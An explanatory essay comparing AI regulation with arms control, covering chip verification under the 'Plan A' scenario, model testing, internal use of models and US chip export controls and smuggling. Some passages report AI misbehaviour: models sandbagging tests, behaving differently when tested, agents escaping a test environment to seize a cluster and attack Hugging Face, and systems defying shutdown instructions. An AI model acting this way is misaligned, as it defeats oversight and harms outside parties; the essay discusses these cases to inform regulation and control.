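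Officials can find the largest data centres in satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared such images with public claims about two sites, one in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis. It found that the announcements did not always match the activity on the ground, so a regulator who relied on company paperwork could be badly wrong about what existed. Inspectors with access to a building could also count the chips inside, which satellites can't do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that physical inspections could start immediately if governments granted access.

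### The chip rules in Plan A

In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that they call Plan A because it is a recommendation and not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Each country regulates its own companies, and because neither trusts the other, each also sends auditors to check. The main rules are:

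- Chip factories register with the government, admit inspectors and sell only to licensed customers.
- Companies that buy the chips also register and admit inspectors, and they need permission to resell.
- Data centres register too, and must show inspectors that they are very secure against cyberattack.
- Data centres that train models publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and must be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run.
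- The chips eventually contain cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt them.

The plan would also stop companies from training new open-weight models.

The auditors would begin with the chips that already exist. Most are in giant data centres, and sales records should lead to many of the others. The AI Futures Project expects the auditors to find 98.5% of existing chips. The two governments would move these chips to approved sites, and factory inspectors would make sure new ones went there too. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says the rules can ignore laptops and small companies' servers because about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres.

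He describes two ways to halt the chips. In one, American chips need a code from China to keep working, Chinese chips need one from the United States, and either country can stop sending codes. If people worry that somebody could hack this system, the United States could build its new data centres in a country like Mongolia and China could build its own in a country like Canada. Each could then seize the other's chips without firing missiles at its cities. The aim is that if the agreement collapses, neither side can use the computing power it has built since signing to race ahead even faster.

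Some of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Astral Codex Ten says the monitoring devices would take one or two years to prepare. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that checking compliance in data centres could be possible "within a few years", given a serious effort and purpose-built hardware. The American think tank IFP recommends that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that the technology has yet to be proven outside a laboratory. The cost seems manageable. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre.

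*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar inspections to enforce a much stricter rule. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would use power-consumption data, whistleblowers and surprise inspections to look for hidden chips. Scher and colleagues admit that the inspections could leak sensitive information and open some paths to authoritarian rule, but they consider the current course more dangerous.

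### The comparison with controlled medicines

Several critics said Plan A would create a global surveillance state. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of its text, replied in Astral Codex Ten that the plan's chip rules are ordinary regulation. He compares them to American rules on medicines such as Xanax, a potentially addictive drug for anxiety. Factories and pharmacies must register and admit inspectors, and pharmacies must also store the drug securely and record each sale in a database that doctors can read. A month's supply still costs about $14. Alexander admits the rules are a nuisance for doctors and patients, who fill in forms, miss prescriptions and sometimes face serious shortages, but he says nobody would call the result a dictatorship.

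He expects the rules to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computation falls by 30% a year. He also guesses that the AI chip industry would go from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries for how annoying their regulation is. This is a rough compromise between his own guess, a chip expert's and an AI model's. The expert's guess was from the 20th to the 95th.

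Consumers would hardly notice, because the rules cover chips like Nvidia's H100, which costs about $40,000, and not the ones in phones and laptops. The plan estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Slow connections and small memories make such a network very inefficient. The largest successful training run on scattered machines reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and even that used specialized AI chips. A government might commandeer a tenth of the world's devices, but not secretly. The plan would revisit this exemption if the production of consumer hardware were on course to double, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current rates. Governments could then cap production or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI.

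The estimate is reassuring about today's most advanced models, but for any fixed level of ability it will soon be out of date. CNAS, another American think tank, projected that the cost of training a model to a given level falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. After five years, a developer could match a model that now takes 100,000 chips to train for the cost of running 100 of those chips for the same length of time. Phones would still be a bad way to do it, but the auditors expect to miss 1.5% of the world's AI chips, which is far more than 100.

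Alexander acknowledges that the agreement would become impossible to verify once academic hardware could train a dangerous AI, and he thinks the two governments should finish their work within a few decades. If CNAS is right, they may have much less time. Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, but it would also make companies publish their research, which would help anyone with a hidden cluster.

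Kokotajlo responds to the worry about hidden clusters by arguing that if a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, the big data centres could get there in a few months, so people who fear the secret project should be even more alarmed by the situation today. This argument is convincing about a race between governments but less so about misuse, because a group that wants a model to help it make a pathogen doesn't have to be first.

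### What the chips are doing

A drug inspector can mostly count pills, because a pill has much the same effect on anyone who takes it. Counting chips is no more sinister than counting pills, and in that respect Alexander's comparison works well. But an inspector can't tell from a count whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous new model.

The blogger thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thinks the comparison with ordinary controls fails here. Large amounts of uranium are useful for bombs and for electricity, and inspectors can check that a power station isn't supplying a bomb programme without monitoring the people who use its electricity. AI chips have countless legitimate uses, and nobody knows a technical method that would catch only the very risky ones and leave the rest private. thedavidsj,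 who played a leading role in advising the American government on chip export controls, spent months looking for one. thedavidsj accepts some export controls and identity checks for customers, but warns that whoever ran a much stricter system could use it to stay in power permanently.

Plan A mostly requires inspectors to tell training from serving customers, which is much easier than judging what each customer is doing. A large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas a few chips can answer a question by themselves. Inspectors could therefore learn a good deal from the amount of traffic between chips without reading it. The plan would keep the data centres that serve customers private and open up only those used for training, so AI researchers would lose far more privacy than the public.

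The distinction between training a model and serving customers is getting harder to draw. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of attempts at a task and the developer trains it on the successful ones. Producing those attempts looks a lot like serving customers. A finished agent can also carry out a cyberattack from a data centre that does no training at all. Somebody would have to look at what the agent is doing to catch that, so the privacy objection applies in full.

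Some of this monitoring already happens without Plan A. In February 2026, a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. Months earlier, OpenAI had banned the shooter's account over violent scenarios. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the police, but the company decided not to. Alexander mentions the case to show that people already live with more surveillance than they realise. It also shows that reading customers' messages may achieve little if a company doesn't know which ones to take seriously.

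Alexander is right that registration, secure buildings and chip counts are ordinary rules, but the halting mechanism is much harder to call ordinary. American nuclear weapons began to need codes in the 1960s, but the American government holds them. No drug company has to let a foreign rival switch off its factory. If hospitals and power grids came to depend on AI, the ability to halt the chips would itself be a weapon.

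Companies could also fool the inspectors. Kokotajlo worries that if auditors came once a month, a company could do whatever it liked as soon as they left. ATF's licence holders can expect an inspection only about once every fifteen years, which is even less of a deterrent. A company might also disguise dangerous training as harmless safety research, and only an expert would notice. Kokotajlo therefore wants training centres to publish their activity logs continuously, so that rival companies and foreign governments could look for problems. Rivals have the expertise and a motive, so they would probably catch more than a small team of officials. But companies would have to give up far more trade secrets than any arms maker has had to.

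### Firing a sample

British law generally forbids selling a gun that has not passed a pressure test called proof. A tester at one of two proof houses, in London and Birmingham, fires cartridges that produce more pressure than the gun should ever have to withstand, usually 25 to 30% more. The tester then looks for cracks and bulges and stamps the gun if it is sound. Several other European countries have similar rules and accept one another's stamps. American law doesn't require proof of civilian guns, so manufacturers test their own, mostly to an industry standard.

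Armies drive and inspect every new tank before they accept it, and put a few through much longer trials. They can't test-fire every missile, because firing uses it up, so they fire a few picked at random from each batch and accept the rest if enough work. The US Army calls this "fly-to-buy".

The mathematics is simple. If a share *p* of the missiles in a large batch is faulty, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no faulty ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*:

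| Faulty missiles in the batch | Chance that 5 out of 5 work | Chance that 22 out of 22 work |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 32% |
| 10% | 59% | 10% |
| 30% | 17% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 3% | Almost zero |

Five good shots therefore rule out a terrible batch but not a mediocre one. Armies also inspect the components and the production line, partly because they can't afford to fire 22 missiles every time. But even a small sample is informative, because the missiles in a batch share a design, materials and a production line, and the tester chooses which to fire. A missile also works much the same way on a test range as in a war, and it changes slowly in storage.

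These tests have a narrower purpose than tests of AI models. A proof house checks that a gun won't burst in its owner's hands, not how the owner will use it. An army wants its missile to be dangerous, as long as it hits the right target. Officials who test an AI model want to know whether it could harm strangers, which proof houses have never had to test because guns are already known to be able to.

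### Testing a model

A model is in one way easier to test than a missile, because every copy is identical and testers can run a single copy as often as they like. But a model's behaviour depends on the task, so testers have to choose a sample of tasks, and they can't draw it at random from everything people will ask later.

Even a random sample would have to be enormous to catch rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of a million. A tester who tries 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. That failure rate would be excellent for a missile, but if customers give the model a billion tasks, it will do something dangerous about 1,000 times. Attackers can raise that number by searching for requests that trigger the dangerous behavior and repeating them.

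Testers may also not know what to look for. An engineer designs a missile to fly a chosen distance, but an AI developer trains a model and then tries to find out what it can do. Scher and colleagues write that nobody can say with certainty how a model would act in situations unlike its training. A tester who never thinks to try a certain kind of biology question will not discover that the model can answer it.

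The model may also change after the test. The developer can train it further, give it a longer memory or connect it to new tools. Suppose the agent made by Heron, the imaginary company from the discussion of licensing, passes its tests on Monday, and on Friday Heron lets it send emails and spend money. The weights are the same and the test results are still accurate, but the agent can now do things nobody tested. If an army's supplier changes a missile's guidance system, the army can test the new version before it buys any more. An AI company may make changes every week, so a regulator would have to decide which ones are big enough to need another test. The company would have good reason to describe its changes as small.

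A product that performs differently during a test is a more serious problem. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of British government research, reported in January that some models could deliberately do badly on tests when prompted to, but that there was not yet evidence of them doing so spontaneously. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reports that its pre-release tests of newer models indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

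Running more tests wouldn't solve this problem. If a model behaves well whenever its surroundings look like a test, 10,000 tests are hardly better than ten. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but developers also train models on more and more varied situations, which may make the remaining differences between tests and real use easier for a model to detect.

Tests can still reveal dangerous abilities. If a model guides a beginner through a dangerous experiment during a test, officials know it can do so. Passing a test is much weaker evidence of safety for a model than a proof house's stamp is for a gun, which is another reason to base a law on the tests that models fail.

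### In use before it leaves the factory

A tank isn't used until it leaves the factory, but AI companies start using a model long before they sell it, to write software, run experiments and help build the next model. Inspecting a model only when it goes on sale would therefore miss an important part of what it does.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) concluded in October that risks are now appearing earlier, during development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that outside testers have mostly examined models through external interfaces before deployment, although much of the risk depends on how developers use and supervise those models internally. This is the main reason for placing evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei and the draft SAFE AI Act propose.

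OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, before OpenAI had sold or released the models involved, so a rule about releases wouldn't have applied. IFP reports that several copies of the models worked together to break out of a closed test environment, take over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attack outside services. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast, the attack was set off by a test of the models' hacking skills, which used a task so difficult that its designers weren't sure anyone could do it. The models used previously unknown software flaws to get out, apparently to find the answers to the test.

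Using a model to build its successor has no real equivalent in an arms factory. A badly adjusted machine tool may produce bad tank parts, but an inspector can measure the parts. If a model with a hidden fault writes the training code for the next one, or chooses the examples it learns from, the fault could carry over in a form that nobody recognises. IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers spent a similar amount of time on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the humans by 23%. A company that gets results like that will want to give its models more of the research, and its staff will have to check work they could not have done themselves.

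Current laws cover little of this. California requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but not approval. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, including insufficient controls on training, containment and internal use before release. Britain's AI Security Institute is not a regulator. It tests models with the companies' voluntary cooperation, and a company could legally refuse it early access.

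One way to regulate internal use is to limit how far a company's private models may get ahead of its public ones, a near-term policy listed in *AI 2040*. This would keep the public better informed and stop a company from quietly building up a large advantage. However, a company could comply by releasing its private model sooner, which a regulator would not want if that model were very good at hacking into banks.

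Kokotajlo also suggests making frontier companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He thinks they now use perhaps half for research. Inspectors could check the split without judging whether any model was safe, and he guesses that the rule would slow progress by 25 to 50%. But it would limit only the amount of internal work, and the models that attacked Hugging Face could have done so on a small fraction of OpenAI's chips.

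### No user to license

Most arms law works by screening and punishing the people who use weapons. An AI agent also starts with a person's instruction, but it can choose steps the person didn't ask for and wouldn't have allowed.

Licensing users could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, though it might have kept the same models away from a thief. OpenAI's researchers were entitled to use their own models and were running a safety test, so they would all have passed a background check. The attack didn't look like the work of a criminal either. Kokotajlo says Hugging Face was confused because the intruder went after cybersecurity data instead of trying to steal money. Holding OpenAI responsible afterwards might make it more careful next time, but that is enough only if the first accident is small.

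Landmines are probably the closest thing in arms law to a weapon without a user. A mine may explode under a child years after a soldier lays it. Most governments have dealt with this by joining a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines altogether, not by licensing soldiers. A separate agreement, which the United States has accepted, requires at least 90% of the anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. No more than one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days.

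A regulator could set similar rules for AI agents, such as permissions that expire unless a person renews them. The comparison is limited, since a mine can't move, copy itself or interfere with its own timer. Some AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down, so a timer that depends on the agent's cooperation may not be enough.

Plan A's halting mechanism would be more reliable in this respect, because it would stop the chips whatever the model on them was doing. The plan would also make data centres' outside connections so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades, which would make it hard for an agent to move to chips that officials don't control. Both measures would protect against loss of control far more than licensing users would. But somebody would still have to notice the problem and decide to halt the chips. In July,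 according to the 80,000 Hours account, Hugging Face detected the attack and had to tell OpenAI about it.

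## Export controls on missiles and on AI chips

Export permits are the part of arms law that governments have already applied to AI on a large scale. Since 2022 the United States has used them to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The export rules for weapons are older and simpler than those for chips, and there is more evidence about their effects.

### Selling arms abroad

The State Department licenses most American arms exports under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. A company that makes anything on the United States Munitions List must register with the department, even if it never sells abroad, and pay at least $3,000 a year. To export, it normally also needs a licence for each deal.

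Suppose a company in Ohio wants to sell 200 military night-vision sights to the Polish army. Its licence application describes the sights and gives the price, the shipping company and the final user. For more sensitive equipment, the buyer also signs a certificate promising not to pass it on without American permission. Officials compare the names with a watch list, often consult the Pentagon, and then refuse the licence or grant it, sometimes with conditions. They must notify Congress of the largest sales. Congress can vote to block a sale, but it has never stopped one that way.

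The conditions still apply after delivery. Under a programme called Blue Lantern, American embassy staff check several hundred deals a year, sometimes by visiting the buyer's warehouse. They can check only a small share of the licences, so they concentrate on deals that look suspicious.

The law also covers knowledge. If the Ohio company shows the design of its sights to an engineer from India in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India. This is called a deemed export, and the company needs a licence first. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign for this purpose. Arms makers cope by hiring mostly Americans for sensitive work. A similar rule would disrupt AI companies much more, because they recruit researchers from all over the world.

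A deliberate violation can mean up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Companies usually settle. In August 2024 RTX, which makes missiles and radars, agreed to pay $200 million over 750 alleged violations. Some involved technical data that went to China, and others involved employees who took laptops containing controlled data to Russia, Iran and Lebanon. The State Department let RTX spend half the money on improving its compliance.

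RTX had reported the violations itself. Large arms makers often do, because the Pentagon is their main customer and they need to keep its trust. That makes licensing much easier to enforce than one would expect from the small number of checks. Licensing works less well on a new trading company whose owner plans to abandon it soon.

### The missile regime

Refusing an export licence achieves little if the buyer can get the same missile from another country. The Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987 is an attempt to solve this problem. It now has 35 members, including Russia but not China, which has promised to follow some of its rules. The regime is a voluntary arrangement, not a treaty, and has no inspectors or power to punish anyone. Its members agree on a list of controlled items and a set of guidelines, and each applies them through its own export licences.

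The list has two categories. The first contains complete rockets and drones above the regime's limits for range and payload, along with their major parts, such as rocket stages. Members should have a strong presumption against exporting these, whatever the buyer's stated purpose, and should never export factories for making them. The second category contains smaller systems, materials and components, many of which have civilian uses, and members decide on these case by case. If one member refuses a sale, the others are supposed to consult it before selling the same thing to the same buyer.

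Dinshaw Mistry's *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003), which examines missile programmes country by country, found that the regime worked best against countries that depended on Western technology and were vulnerable to American pressure, and much less well against those that had another supplier or strong industries of their own. Wyn Bowen's *The Politics of Ballistic Missile Nonproliferation* (2000) emphasises the leading role of the United States, which used sanctions and diplomacy as well as licences. These other measures make the regime's own effect hard to isolate.

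The cancellation of Argentina's Condor II is the best-known success of missile export controls. In the 1980s the Argentine air force was developing a missile that could carry 500 kg for perhaps 1,000 km. Iraq and Egypt were partners, and a group of European companies supplied much of the technology. The suppliers' governments then put pressure on them. In 1988 American agents arrested an Egyptian-born rocket engineer in California who was trying to send Egypt a heat-resistant material for missiles. Egypt withdrew from the project. Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, wanted better relations with Washington, and his government cancelled the missile in 1991. Argentina joined the Missile Technology Control Regime two years later.

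Export controls made the Condor II missile slower and more expensive to develop, which gave its opponents time to stop it. But the opponents had other reasons to want it stopped. Argentina was short of money, and its civilian leaders, who had recently replaced a military dictatorship, had little wish to give the air force a new weapon. If the generals had still been in power, the same shortage of parts might only have delayed the missile.

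North Korea got its first Scud missiles from Egypt before the Missile Technology Control Regime existed, took them apart and learned to make them. By the 1990s it was selling a larger missile, the Nodong, to Iran and Pakistan, which based their Shahab-3 and Ghauri missiles on it. China also helped Pakistan with its missiles. None of these countries was a member of the regime, so no member's licensing office could refuse the sales.

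Even so, North Korea didn't test a missile that could reach the American mainland until 2017, thirty years after the MTCR began. Nobody knows how much of that delay was due to export controls and how much to poverty and the difficulty of the engineering. Denying parts seems to stop a programme permanently only if the government loses interest before it finds another source. In a 2003 article, *Beyond the MTCR*, Mistry therefore proposed adding measures such as bans on flight tests, which would limit what countries do as well as what they can buy.

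### Satellites and drones

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can usually carry a warhead. India's Agni missile, first tested in 1989, used much the same solid-fuel first stage as the country's first satellite launcher. The Missile Technology Control Regime therefore puts large space rockets in its strictest category, although its guidelines say that it is not designed to impede national space programmes.

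In practice, the controls did impede India's civilian space programme. In 1991 a Russian agency agreed to supply India with rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen, and with the technology to make them. The United States objected and imposed sanctions on both sides. In 1993 Russia agreed to sell the engines without the technology, so India had to develop its own, which first flew successfully in 2014. These engines are good for launching heavy satellites but bad for missiles, because the hydrogen has to be kept extremely cold and a fuelled rocket can't be stored for long. India had already tested an Agni missile with a range of about 5,000 km in 2012. The controls had delayed the civilian programme more visibly than the military one.

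The United States, a member of the missile regime, loosened its export rules for large drones after losing sales to China. It had treated its bigger armed drones as if they were missiles and refused to sell them to several friendly countries, some of which bought similar drones from China instead. In September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft, which the missile regime does not cover. Buyers still need permission, but the department no longer presumes that it will refuse. In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to send certain other drones to partners and allies, according to JD Supra's *BIS Revises Export Controls for Semiconductors and UAVs*.

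The American argument was that refusing a sale does no good if the customer can buy the same thing elsewhere. This is sometimes true, but it also suits companies that want to sell, and it makes a control hard to maintain once a competitor appears.

### The chip as a component

Chips are the AI input most like a missile part. They are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and a serious AI project needs a great many. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) compares chips to uranium enrichment equipment, because a country that can't get that equipment can't make the final product. In April 2026, Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told Congress that supplying China with the best AI chips was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the race to the moon (Bloomberg Law, *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against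 China*, 2026).

But a chip seller has far more innocent customers than a seller of missile parts, because companies buy AI chips by the hundred thousand for ordinary work such as answering customers' questions. People can also use chips without possessing them. A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet, without any shipment to China that customs officers could inspect.

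The Wassenaar Arrangement is the international body that covers dual-use electronics. Its 42 member countries have kept common lists of weapons and dual-use goods since 1996, and each country controls the listed items through its own licences. China isn't a member, but Russia is, and it can block any change to the lists because changes need unanimous agreement. The United States therefore introduced its chip rules alone, then put pressure on the few allies that mattered most, including the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, has argued that the allies need new legal powers to control items outside the four main export control regimes, as well as more money for enforcement.

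The United States also claims authority over some products made abroad. If a foreign factory uses American technology or equipment to make an advanced chip, the chip may need an American licence. The missile regime has no rule this strong. The American rule works only because it is hard to make chips without American technology.

### The rules since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the chip rules. The list below comes mainly from CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* for the early years and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) for the later ones.

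| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exports to China of the fastest AI chips, and of tools for making advanced chips, need a licence |
| October 2023 | New tests catch redesigned chips, and the rules extend to 43 more countries |
| December 2024 | China can no longer buy the fast memory that AI chips need, and 140 more companies go on a blacklist |
| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system for chips, which the next administration declines to enforce |
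| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, needs a licence too, until July |
| January 2026 | BIS will consider sales of the better H200 to China case by case |
| November 2026 | Data centres abroad need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies |

The first rule had two thresholds, one for a chip's processing power and one for the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. The limit on data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept most of the power of its best chip but exchanged data at 300 gigabytes per second. Russia used the same tactic when it advertised a missile with a range just below the missile regime's limit. BIS dropped the data-exchange test a year later and added one for computing power per unit of chip area. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new rules.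 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit, she would control the new version the next day, but BIS didn't require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

The policy changed direction in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Until then BIS had started from a presumption that it would refuse. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, it decides case by case if the exporter meets conditions that include the following:

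- The exporter's total shipments of the chip to China are no more than half of its shipments to American customers, and they don't delay American orders.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application says.
- The buyer screens its own customers, so that banned organisations can't use the chips over the internet.
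- The exporter lists remote users based in China, Russia and six other places, or owned by companies there.

The laboratory test is a sensible response to the redesigned chips, and it resembles test-firing a few missiles from a batch. The customer checks are weaker because they happen inside China, where BIS has to rely on a buyer that may be legally required to help the Chinese government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also finds that the policy creates ambiguity and is hard to enforce.

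IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit the export of up to one million chips. That would be more computing power than smugglers had probably taken to China before the rule. Policing smuggling may achieve little if the government also approves sales on that scale.

The November rule covers rented chips. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. That amount equals the output of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, worth roughly $30 million. At 10^15 operations a second each, these chips would take more than four years to reach California's training threshold of 10^26 operations, but five months to reach Europe's 10^25.

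The rule also requires licences for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the commerce secretary considers those countries especially likely to be used as transit points (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule formally repeals most of the January 2025 system, including its category for model weights.

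Congress wants to go further. Three chip bills are now part of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days as of 8 December, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The Match Act covers chip-making machines, and its sponsors want Dutch and Japanese rules to match the American ones, according to FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026). The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location. China has objected to all three bills since the summer, according to Chow's *Beijing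 denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

A fixed ban would be harder for one president to reverse than a rule that BIS can rewrite without public consultation, but it would be slower to adapt when Nvidia designs a new chip.

### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the AI computing power there. The range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

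The researchers reached the figure in two ways. They first added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, but allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. They then estimated how many dealers were selling banned chips inside China and how many each sold. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. The agreement is encouraging, although both methods used some of the same news reports.

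Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the documented total. One involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder, Wally Liaw, with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion of chips to China (Gerut 2026, Fortune). The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it counted the company's equipment.

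Epoch AI treated the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases as separate in April. On 8 December prosecutors added Sam Shao as a defendant in the Supermicro case, alleging that he used his companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). If that is true, the documented total may count some chips twice. The median would then be too high, but most of the uncertainty would still come from undetected smuggling.

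In the Supermicro case, according to the prosecutors, a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers it had no room to use, and brokers sent most of them on to China. American inspectors who came to check saw replicas of the servers. The Justice Department says one of Shao's companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radars, so the older export controls on missiles and the newer ones on chips applied to some of the same people. Liaw is awaiting trial. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*.

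Other evidence suggests these were not isolated cases. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In October 2026 police arrested a California businessman for allegedly smuggling servers worth more than $300 million, according to the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The research group C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and institutes bought restricted chips through little-known companies, though only 56 chips in six months. Smuggling can also begin with a legal sale inside the United States, where some Chinese-owned companies have bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS investigation described in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia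 AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

### The bureau that has to stop them

Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal year 2024, less than a tenth of the value of the chips in the Supermicro case alone. It has raised the bureau's budget since. BIS had fewer than 600 staff in total, while ATF has 722 investigators just to inspect gun and explosives businesses. About a dozen BIS officers worked abroad, checking buyers worldwide. The bureau also licenses exports of machine tools, aircraft parts and hunting rifles.

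*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 in which smugglers used much the same route, through shell companies and false paperwork. This is discouraging, because smugglers usually change their route when it becomes dangerous. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may also lack influence over its own rules. When it announced the November rule, it said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (BIS, 2026).

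More money for enforcement would probably help. The State Department can license arms exports with few inspections because the exporters have a lot to lose, but chip controls need more inspections because many of the brokers they target have very little to lose. If chips could report their own location, a small staff could check far more of them. Location reporting would have exposed a warehouse full of fake servers, but it would not show that a legally installed chip was being rented to a customer the controls are meant to exclude.

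### Did the controls buy time?

Supporters of chip export controls can point to the gap in computing capacity between China and the United States. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimated in November that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives further reasons for the gap, including high defect rates and a supply of Chinese chips split among many developers. McGuire (2025), who helped write American technology controls, told Congress that controls on chips and chipmaking tools are among the most powerful instruments the United States has.

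Kyle Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, gave Congress a more mixed account in April. He thinks the controls slowed Chinese AI in the short term by making large amounts of computing power hard to get, but also persuaded China's leaders to build a complete chip industry of their own. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025 Chinese companies had 41%, about half of it Huawei's. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* agrees that the controls clearly accelerated China's effort to build its own chip industry.

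These accounts are compatible, because a control can slow a country for five years and still leave it more independent after ten, as happened with India's rocket engines. Controls on chipmaking tools are meant to prevent that independence. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories have to print each layer of a chip in several steps, which ruins more chips and raises the cost. But a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of such a machine, though Chan expects it to take years to become useful.

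A more serious objection is that Chinese developers can make good models with fewer chips. They have worked hard on efficiency. Many of their models, for instance, activate only a small part of the network for each word and store numbers less precisely to save memory. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a site with 7% of another's computing power could do the same work about eighteen months later. Export controls that maintain today's gap in computing power might therefore delay Chinese developers by about a year and a half in reaching any given ability. Chan estimates that Chinese models actually lag by several months or more, which is probably a shorter delay. He attributes their progress to smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation as well as efficiency.

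A year and a half may be useful in a military competition, but it is short compared with what the missile regime achieved in its best cases, where governments changed their minds while waiting for parts. Nothing suggests that China is losing interest in AI. Chip controls also affect only who has the computing power, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face used no smuggled chips.

### Evidence that could settle it

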